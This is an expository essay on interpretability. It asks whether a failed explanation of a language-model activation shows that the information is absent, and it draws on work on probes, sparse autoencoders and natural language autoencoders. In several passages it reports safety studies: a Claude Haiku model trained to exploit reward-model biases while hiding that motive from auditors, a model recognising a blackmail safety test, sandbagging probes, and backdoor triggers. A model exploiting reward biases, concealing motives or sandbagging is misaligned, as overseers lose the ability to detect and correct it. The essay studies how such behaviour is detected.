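# Whether a Failed Explanation Shows That an Activation Lacks the Information

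## What explanation methods read and what their failure leaves open

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, researchers study activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. Many methods take an activation and report what it contains, such as that the text is in French or that the user is probably a doctor. Here, "explainer" means any such method, and "target model" means the model under study.

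Explainers often fail to report the information a researcher is looking for. One possible cause is an information limit, where the activation does not hold the information, so no explainer could report it from that activation. The other is an explainer bottleneck, where the activation holds the information but it is lost because of the explainer, its training or its output format. The missing report alone does not show which cause is responsible. The difference matters most when people use explainers to check whether a model is safe. Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a regulator may take a missing explanation for exoneration.

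*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports an example of this problem. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in English and one that rebuilds the activation from that description. During training, the researchers scored their NLAs on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. On one of these, Classification, the score of the NLA for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the activation they chose may lack the relevant information, that the evaluation may be noisy, and that the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect describer. The score alone does not show which of these is right. The researchers also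 note that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tasks. The text therefore most likely contained the information needed for Classification, but it remains unclear whether the activation did.

### What an activation is

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector changes as it passes through the model's layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a running sum:

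h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output), added up over layers 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector for the token by itself. Attention modules add information from other positions, and the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform what has accumulated at a single position. This running total is called the residual stream. We use "activation" to mean the residual stream's value at one layer and one token position.

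The information an activation can hold therefore depends on the token and layer it is taken from. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at token 40 contains nothing about token 41 beyond what the model can predict. And if attention copies a fact from token 12 to token 40 only at layer 20, an explainer that reads the activation at token 40 in layer 10 will not find it.

### Four kinds of explainer

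A probe is a small classifier for one property. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (for example, as French or not French), and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that, for an activation h, w·h + b is positive for the French examples and negative for the rest. In early probing studies, researchers used this method to test whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. A probe outputs only a number, and each new property needs new labels and a new probe.

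A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder rewrites the activation as a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D adds up the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor copy; the second penalises the use of many or large coefficients, with λ setting the balance. Nothing in this objective requires a direction to mean anything to a person, as Šekrst and Geld point out. The names come later, when a person or another model examines the inputs on which a direction is most active and writes down what they have in common.

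An activation oracle is a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about an activation inserted into its input. The training examples come from transcripts in which the answer is already known. In one example, a user has asked the assistant for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and is trained to mention such paradoxes in its answer. Researchers can ask an oracle about anything, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction.

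An NLA produces a few short paragraphs about the activation without being given a question. Whether they mention the property of interest depends on what training rewarded.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An NLA has two parts, both initialized from the target model. The verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, starts as a full copy. The reconstructor, which turns text back into an activation, starts as a copy cut off after layer ℓ, the layer under study, with a learned linear map and offset applied to its output. For the three Claude models in the main evaluations, layer ℓ was two-thirds of the way through the network.

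1. In a warm start, the researchers cut text snippets at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of the text up to that point, under instructions to describe what a language model would be using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Without this step the verbalizer's output is nonsense.
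2. The researchers draw a fresh batch of activations and scale each to length 1.
3. For each activation h, the verbalizer samples one or more descriptions.
4. The reconstructor converts each description into a vector ĥ, and the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how far it missed.
5. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression towards h. The verbalizer takes a step of reinforcement learning, in which a smaller distance earns a larger reward and a penalty discourages drift from the writing style of the warm start.
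6. The cycle repeats from step 2.

The score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the remaining squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would leave. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs 0.6 to 0.8.

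Reconstruction improved a good deal in training while Classification hardly moved. This may be because FVE measures variance, and a property can matter greatly to a reader while accounting for very little of it. If a yes-or-no property accounts for a thousandth of the variance, leaving it out of every description lowers FVE by about 0.001, so training barely rewards the verbalizer for including it. A good FVE is also weak evidence that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to pick out the activation, and that a false description can do this as well as a true one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent replication on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, supports their argument. An NLA whose warm start used deliberately false descriptions ended at an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary version, with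 nearly all its claims still false.

### Where information can drop out

Between the text and the person who draws a conclusion there are five stages:

input text → activation → explainer → written report → reader or judge

Each arrow can lose information. At the first arrow, the target model may never compute the property, or may hold it at some other layer or position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known biases of its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the particular habits that the bias had produced. Earlier work with a different method had also found no such concept in the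 later layers. That agreement makes it plausible that the later layer lacks the information, though both methods could have missed it.

The second arrow, from activation to explainer, depends on what the explainer can detect. Linear probes and SAEs may miss information that the activation stores in a nonlinear form. SAEs also have their own failure, which Barez and colleagues describe as feature absorption. For example, a dictionary direction that should respond to every word beginning with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific direction for "short" has partly replaced it. Anyone relying on the general direction would conclude that the model had not encoded the initial letter. Researchers detect this failure by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly but the SAE direction does not.

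The explainer must then put its result into an output format. An NLA description is under 500 tokens, shorter than the training contexts, so it has to leave out some detail. Some contents may be impossible to express in language at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Such a model may be unable to state the cue in words even where other techniques can detect it. They call this concern speculative, and it had not visibly hampered their audits.

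The last arrow is easy to forget because it lies outside the explainer. In the study of the altered Haiku model, a language model graded the reports that automated auditors had written. The researchers found that their inherited grading scheme gave too little credit to reports that established the hidden motive from the model's internals instead of its training data, so a correct finding could have been recorded as a failure. They amended the scheme and checked it against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

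The three reasons for the flat Classification score fall at different places along this chain. Absence from the activation, the only possible cause here that would be an information limit, belongs to the first arrow. Difficulty of verbalization belongs to the third, and a noisy evaluation mostly to the fourth. The three reasons do not include a verbalizer that is not good enough yet, which would be a fault at the second arrow, but the words "among other possibilities" leave room for it.

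### Why one success outweighs one failure

An activation encodes a property if some decoder can recover the property from it. The property is therefore absent only if every decoder fails, and one failure rules out just one decoder. A single valid success shows that the property is encoded, however many other methods have failed.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this for pairs of inputs. A probe computes its output only from the activation, so if two inputs produce different outputs, their activations must differ. If the outputs are the same, the activations may still differ, because the probe can map different activations to the same output. A probe can therefore show that information is absent only if it preserves everything it reads, and a classifier that reduces a whole vector to one number discards almost all of it. The same problem affects comparisons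 between models. Barez and colleagues caution that even if an SAE finds a direction for confessing earlier faults in a fine-tuned model and none in the original, the original may still have representations that could steer it towards such confessions.

In some measured cases, one explainer did worse than another on the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts a result by Slava Chalnev, who devised the NLA method independently. His descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified those activations better than the describing model did. The activations must have contained whatever the probes recovered and the describing model missed, so at least that part of the shortfall is an explainer bottleneck.

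The word "valid" matters here, as the altered Haiku model shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on the same layer of it. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but never the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA did reveal that idea. This would show that the activations contained the idea and the SAE missed it, unless the NLA's verbalizer supplied the idea from its own weights. It might have, because it began as a copy of the altered model, whose training had included invented documents about reward-model bias. The NLAs for the later layer did not reveal the idea, which is some evidence against this explanation, since their verbalizers presumably started from the same weights.

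A failed explanation is still some evidence that the activation lacks the information. An explainer that reports only what it finds will always fail when the information is absent and sometimes fail when it is present, so each failure makes absence more likely. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the explainer was to succeed if the information was there. If a probe finds a property in 99 of 100 activations known to contain it, its failure on a similar text is strong evidence of absence. The auditors of the altered Haiku model succeeded far less often. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, although it was present every time. If such an auditor examined a new model and found nothing, that would be very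 weak evidence that the model had no hidden motive.

Sometimes the design of a test shows that it had a low chance of success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a safety test. On one test, which gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA estimate was lower than the rate found by reading the transcripts, where the model had written down its suspicion. The researchers had applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of the text. Even at the tokens next to that part, the descriptions did not mention the suspicion.

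## Decide what it means for an activation to encode something

If we say that an activation encodes a property whenever some decoder can recover it, we still have to specify which decoders count. If any mathematical function counts, nearly every activation encodes nearly everything about the preceding text, but if only linear probes count, an activation can fail to encode a fact that the model's next layer can easily extract.

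Saying that an activation encodes a property, such as the user being a doctor, can mean three things. The property is present if activations from doctors' conversations differ statistically from the rest, so that someone with unlimited computing power could learn something about the user's job from the activation. It is extractable if decoders of a stated kind, such as linear probes, can predict it from the activation. It is used if the target model's later computation depends on it, so that changing the part of the activation that carries it would change what the model writes.

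### Mutual information

Claude Shannon's information theory gives presence an exact meaning. Let Y be the property, with value 1 if the user is a doctor and 0 otherwise. The entropy of Y is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

This is 1 bit for a yes-or-no property that is true half the time. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the exact activation A. The mutual information is the difference:

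I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

It is 0 if Y and A are independent and reaches H(Y) if the activation settles the matter completely.

These quantities are averages over a collection of texts. If every user in the collection is a doctor, H(Y) is 0 and the activations carry no information about Y, even if the model's answers depend strongly on the user's job. The averages don't determine whether a particular activation would have been different if the user had been a lawyer, which is a counterfactual question.

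The data processing inequality limits what any explainer can report:

I(Y; report) ≤ I(Y; activation)

It holds only if the explainer has no other access to Y. Random sampling in the explainer doesn't break this condition, because the randomness carries no information about the user. But if the explainer also sees the input text, or if the wording of a question hints at the answer, the report can contain more information about Y than the activation does. The doubt about the altered Haiku model was of this kind, because the verbalizer's own weights gave it another source of information about Y.

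If the condition holds, reports that carry 0.6 bits about Y must come from activations that carry at least 0.6 bits about Y, but if the reports carry 0 bits, the activations could still carry any amount.

The inequality also applies one stage earlier. The model computes the activation from the text, so the activation cannot hold more information about any property of the text than the text itself does. By this measure, a model's layers can only preserve or lose information, which makes it hard to explain what they contribute.

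### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are worthless to someone who cannot break it. Shannon's mutual information does not reflect this difference because it places no limit on the observer's computation.

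Their alternative begins with a predictive family V, the set of decoders that the observer may use. Each decoder f takes an activation and returns a probability for every value of Y. Its loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. Then:

H_V(Y | A) = the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach when it sees the activation

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach without seeing it

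I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | A)

The last line is the usable information. The definition's one technical condition is that a decoder may always ignore the activation and give a constant answer, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a yes-or-no property, a smaller V that still includes all constant guesses can lower this value but not raise it.

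An NLA's FVE score is related to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that when V consists of linear maps that predict a vector and the loss is squared error, usable information equals the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. An NLA's FVE has the same form, with the reconstructor in place of the linear map. It measures how much of the activation this reconstructor can recover from the description.

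Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, since the encrypted text already determines the plain text. But if V contains ordinary language classifiers, they get close to 0 bits from the encrypted text and much more from the plain text, because none of them can decrypt it themselves. Xu and colleagues see the same effect in deep networks, where each layer can make hard-to-extract information readable by a simple decoder.

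Usable information is also easier to estimate from a sample than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples and grows with the complexity of the decoder class V. So if a large probe fails after training on a few hundred activations, the failure may be weak evidence even about what its own class can decode, because there may be too little data to find the best decoder in that class.

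### The XOR example

An activation can contain information that a common kind of decoder cannot extract. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, b₁ and b₂, each an independent fair coin flip with value 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the two differ.

| b₁ | b₂ | Y | b₁b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

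Y is 1 half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The two coordinates together determine Y, so the mutual information between the pair and Y is also 1 bit, although neither coordinate alone carries any information about Y.

Now let V be the linear decoders that logistic regression fits:

P(Y = 1) = σ(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With all weights at zero, the decoder always answers ½ and its average loss is 1 bit. To see whether other weights do better, look at the slope of the loss as w₁ moves away from zero. It is proportional to the average of (½ − Y)b₁, and this is 0, because among the cases with b₁ = 1 the value of Y is 0 as often as 1. The slopes for w₂ and c are 0 for similar reasons. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a flat point is its minimum and no weights can beat 1 bit. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

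Add the product b₁b₂ as a third coordinate. Now

Y = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂

which is linear in the three coordinates. A decoder with the score k(b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ − ½) gives the right answer a probability that approaches 1 as k grows, so the loss can come as close to 0 as one likes and the usable information is the full 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, as before, since anyone with b₁ and b₂ could have worked out the product.

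A claim about what linear decoders can extract, even the claim that they get nothing, has to specify how the decoder turns a score into an answer and how the researcher grades that answer. A decoder that answers 1 whenever b₁ + b₂ exceeds ½ also uses a linear score, but it is right in three of the four cases, and its answers carry about 0.31 bits about Y.

In a language model, the MLPs can compute functions much like this product. If a linear probe fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 12, the property may have been present at layer 10 in a form the probe could not read. Or attention may have brought it in from another token position between those layers, in which case the earlier activation did lack it. We can't tell which happened from the two probe scores.

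### The claim that activations lose nothing

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) claims that, with probability one, an ordinary language model is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different final-layer activations at the last token. That activation would therefore determine the whole prompt. The theorem covers models that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. It assumes that the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. It also assumes that the initial parameters are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

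1. For two prompts, take the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting.
3. The function is not zero everywhere, because some parameters do separate the prompts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token at which they differ into the last position.
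4. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it cannot press a region with positive volume into a set of measure zero. Training therefore preserves the result.
5. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for counterexamples. They compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collision.

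They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the activation at that position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last one is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from it to future work.

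From this they conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing." This follows in Shannon's sense of information, because if the activation determines the prompt and the prompt determines Y, then the activation determines Y. The information limit would then never occur for a property of the text so far, so every failed explanation of such a property would be an explainer bottleneck.

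The kind of presence the theorem guarantees is useless for diagnosing a failure, because it would hold for almost any question a researcher could ask about the text. If a prompt contains two long numbers, the last activation contains every digit of their product, whether or not the model can multiply. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to each layer separately, so an activation in an early layer would also contain whatever the model computes from the prompt in later layers. The theorem does not cover properties that the text leaves open, such as whether a user who claims to be a doctor is one, so these can be absent even in Shannon's sense.

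The proof also treats parameters and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Von Strauss points out that the possible parameters then form a grid, and the guarantee that training preserves injectivity no longer applies. He tested models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families on prompts from 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the models' weights, rather than the activations, to 4 bits.

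von Strauss measures how close a model comes to a collision by its margin m, the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts in a set. If noise moves every activation by less than m/2, no two can meet. If it can move them by more than m/2, it can push the closest pair onto the same point. Each new prompt in the set can only lower the margin, so a margin measured on a sample is an upper limit on the margin for all prompts.

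Ordinary computation produces this kind of noise. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of the small model TinyLlama-1.1B in two common 16-bit number formats. For the same prompt, the last-layer activations differed by an average distance of 0.93, with a relative error below 1.3%. This distance is roughly 900,000 times the collision threshold of 0.000001 used by Nikolaou and colleagues. Distances in different models are not directly comparable, and a difference between formats need not make two prompts indistinguishable. But a decoder that has to work in both formats can make little use of differences as small as that threshold.

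### Presence in principle and recovery in practice

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can find the function that inverts it. How often that succeeds depends heavily on the search. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 10-token web texts from GPT-2's last-layer activations, with access to every position. For each token, they adjusted a trial vector until the model's activation matched the target, then tested the nearest real tokens. With up to 600 adjustment steps and 100 candidates, they recovered 35% of the texts exactly. They recovered 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The samples differed in size, but the model and the type of text were the same. SIPIT recovered all of a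 set of 100 such texts and was much faster. Someone who had tried only the 600-step search might have concluded that GPT-2 discards most of its input.

Recovery from a single activation is harder. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct passages from their last-token activations. It recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token passages and a smaller share in longer ones. They describe the last token as an information bottleneck. If the injectivity theorem applies to their target models, the activation also contains the information about the tokens the decoder missed, and the bottleneck is the decoder's ability to extract it.

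A claim that an activation lacks some information is therefore useful only if it specifies a class of decoders and a tolerance. "The activation does not contain the user's profession" is almost certainly false if the conversation states the profession. A researcher could instead make a claim that others can test and that could be true, such as that no linear probe trained on 50,000 labelled activations gains more than 0.02 bits about the profession, even when the probe only has to work in one number format.

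### Which decoders should count

Researchers argued about the choice of decoder before anyone proved the injectivity theorem. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang warned that a powerful probe may learn a linguistic task by itself, so its success reveals little about the model. They favoured probes that do well on the real task and badly on a control task with arbitrary labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. They define probing as the estimation of mutual information. For any probe q,

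I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | A)

where H_q is the probe's average loss. Every probe gives a lower bound, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

They then show that, under their own definition, if every sentence gives a unique set of vectors, the language model BERT contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so running a probe to find this out is unnecessary. They conclude that research should turn to ease of extraction, but they don't define it. They note a lack of attempts to do so, though a footnote mentions Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

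Their experiments include a clear case of a decoder failing to extract information that a vector should contain. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and, as a baseline, from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. They assume that BERT's vectors are unique, so each one determines which word it belongs to and should contain at least as much information as that word's fastText vector. But BERT gave the better estimate in only five languages. In Turkish, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, although the researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this result, which should be impossible under their assumption, to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data.

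*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the dispute by proving that randomised controls on the labels and on the representations are equivalent. Usable information narrows it further, because each side can be seen as choosing a different V. The strongest decoder is the best choice for showing that an explainer missed something, because one valid success is enough. But a strong decoder can mislead when the question is whether the target model has worked something out. If the prompt asks for 17 × 23, a decoder that can multiply may recover the two numbers from the activation and answer 391, even if the target model never computed the product. A linear probe that recovers products it did not see in training is better evidence that the model did the multiplication, because a linear map of the two factors cannot compute their product.

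### Whether the model uses the information

Information that can be extracted from an activation may play no part in what the model does. For example, Barez and colleagues describe information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task does not require.

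Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. A researcher runs the model on a text, changes an activation at one layer and position, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with the original. In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on a different text. In amnesic probing, the researcher erases one property from the representation and leaves the rest as intact as possible. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this method to BERT, for instance by erasing part-of-speech information and measuring the effect on word prediction. The results showed that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean the model was using it.

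*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Something similar to the final-layer result must happen in language models, because the last layer's activation at token 12, for example, cannot affect the prediction that follows token 40, whatever information it contains.

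The middle-layer result shows that a model can use information that a given probe cannot extract. The model's later layers also act as a decoder, and they can compute functions that the probe cannot. Patching shows that a token influences the answer, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the token carries the count itself or some intermediate signal.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model. A probe along one direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15. Its accuracy peaked at 100% at layer 5, where intervening along the same direction also had the largest effect. The probe narrowed the search to a wide range of early layers, but it did not single out layer 5 or predict that the intervention would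 succeed.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials on which a language model gave the wrong answer. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still picked the right answer on 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper describes the information as present but not used. The probe result alone supports the slightly weaker claim that the information did not decide the output, since it may have made the right answer more likely without making it the most likely.

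An intervention that doesn't change the model's output is about as ambiguous as a failed probe. The model may have a second copy of the information at another position, or the intervention may have erased only the part that a linear probe can read. A change in the output is stronger evidence that the model uses the information, if the intervention did not disturb much else.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

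Some interpretability researchers argue that methods such as SAEs, which analyze only one layer's activations, find features of the activations that may not be features of the model. They define a feature of the model as a quantity that the model uses in its computation.

One of their examples is a model with two inputs, x and y, that always fall on a complicated curve in the data. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but its activations still trace the curve, so an analyst who studies them will find a pattern that plays no part in the computation. Another example has red and blue squares and circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, which makes two active features for each object. Training an SAE with four directions will favour one direction for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one is active at a time. In a third example, ten neurons jointly approximate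 x², and the next layer reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space. Only the next layer's weights make that direction special, so an analyst can't identify it from the activations alone.

Critics reply that a different breakdown can still be good. A person who knows that the model represents red squares and red circles has learned something true and understandable, and can add the effects of both on later layers to get the effect of red. The critics also suggest training the SAE to account for each feature's effect on the output, which would remove patterns like the unused curve.

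The original researchers answer that the critics have conceded the point by bringing in the model's later computation. They add that defending an SAE as one of several ways to break down an activation would also justify using raw neuron values, which describe the activation perfectly but which nobody finds readable. The critics accept this comparison only in part, because an SAE sometimes reveals which concepts are represented, unlike raw neurons.

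Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what the method is for. For monitoring, a readable list of concepts may be enough even if the model divides them up differently, but explaining why a model acted as it did seems to require information about the later layers. NLAs are open to the same objection as SAEs, since their training doesn't depend on whether later layers read what a description mentions. A search can also miss information because the method and the model divide up concepts differently. If an SAE dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" but no "red", a search for "red" will fail even though the model reads colour directly.

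## Check the scoring, the layer and the token position

When an explainer seems to have failed, a researcher can check whether the test marked a good answer as wrong before training anything new. The researcher can also check whether the activation came from a layer or token that lacks the information, while the model holds it somewhere else.

### Good explanations that score zero

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe SAE directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For each direction, the trained model had to state which kinds of text, such as the names of cities, make it active. The reference answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which a language model had labelled each direction from example texts. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each new description against its label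 from 0 to 1.

The researchers then took 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and looked for the cause by hand.

| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor reference label | 43.5% |
| Explainer error with no other excuse | about 27% |
| Direction that is rarely active | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

In one case, the direction was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The Neuronpedia label was about computing terms, but the explainer described phrases that mark a contrast, which fits the examples much better.

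Poor labels and judging mistakes together account for more than half of the zeros. Li and colleagues also count the rarely active directions as explainer errors, though they consider these hard to avoid because a direction active less than 0.001% of the time provides very few examples. With these included, explainer errors account for about 45% of the zeros.

Examining the zeros can only find scores that were too low. Some high scores may be too generous, because the researchers told the judge to pick the higher mark when it was unsure between the top two. They also compared the judge with a person on 100 pairs of descriptions. The two agreed on 64 pairs and had opposite preferences on only 3. On the other 33, one saw a tie and the other did not.

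Li and colleagues also used a score that does not depend on the labels. A simulator, which is another language model, sees only the description and predicts how active the direction will be at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. The best explainer reached 0.456, slightly above the Neuronpedia labels at 0.433. Under the judge's score, the explainers looked much worse than the labels, reaching at most 77% while the labels get 100% by construction.

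### Rewording the question

An activation oracle can also fail because of how the researcher asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw swings of about 10% from simple changes. In their Safety Sandbagging test (sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability), they asked the oracle either why the assistant had answered as it did or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second wording contains a hypothesis that the oracle can simply confirm, so a higher score with that wording may come from the hint rather than the activation.

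Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, questioned an oracle for Qwen3-8B about maths problems that the model had solved without writing out any steps. The wording "What is the model computing? Show each step." did far better than the others, even very similar ones. Anyone who had tried only one of the other wordings would have underestimated what the oracle could report.

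The remedy is to ask each question in many phrasings. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA descriptions reveal things about a text that Qwen3-8B cannot report from the text itself. They asked about the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question in 32 ways. Qwen3-8B answered each version once with the text and once with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing, so the result does not depend on a favorable choice of phrasing.

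Reading some of the raw answers also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their oracles heavily early on to reproduce the text before an activation. In one test, these oracles kept reproducing text instead of attempting the question. From the score alone, a reader would conclude that they had looked for the information and not found it.

### How repeated measurement gives a noise ceiling

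A noise ceiling is the score that a perfect explainer would get on an imperfect test. Suppose the property is yes-or-no and a share e of the reference labels is wrong. A perfect explainer would then agree with the labels only 1 − e of the time. A researcher can estimate e by having the same items labelled twice, independently. Two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

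a = (1 − e)² + e²

and, if fewer than half the labels are wrong,

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If the two sets of labels agree on 82% of items, e is 0.10 and the ceiling is 90%. An explainer that is truly right with probability p will score

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

provided its mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. With e at 0.10, a score of 86% means that p is 0.95. The 82% is made up, but 86% is where the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 finished on Classification. If that test were this noisy, the NLA would be right 95% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of its apparent shortfall would come from the scoring.

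The ceiling accounts only for variation in the steps the researcher repeats. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so a second description of the same activation will differ from the first. The question, the grader, the reference label and the explainer's training can also vary. Bazzani and Mossing trained each kind of NLA three times from different random seeds. They did not use their test of whether descriptions reveal a fabrication to compare kinds of NLA, because its results differed too much among the three copies.

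Hu and Greenblatt measured the noise from their graders. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description on seven questions, and the final grade was the median. For each question they report Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The graders' agreement score was 0.985 on whether the description predicted the model's answer, but only 0.594 on whether it gave the intermediate values of the calculation and 0.517 on whether it identified the mistake behind a wrong answer. A score of 0.517 means the graders disagreed almost half as much as they would have by chance. Hu and Greenblatt conclude that a single grade is not very reliable on the last two questions. The median of five grades was more stable.

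Repeating the grading does not reveal a bias that all the graders share. To look for one, Hu and Greenblatt took descriptions of problems that the model had got wrong and told the graders that the model had answered correctly. This should not have affected the grade for whether the description pointed to the correct answer, but that grade rose slightly. The graders had apparently been less likely to credit a description with the correct answer when the model had given a different one. All five copies of the grader could share this bias and still agree perfectly, which would make a ceiling based on their agreement too high.

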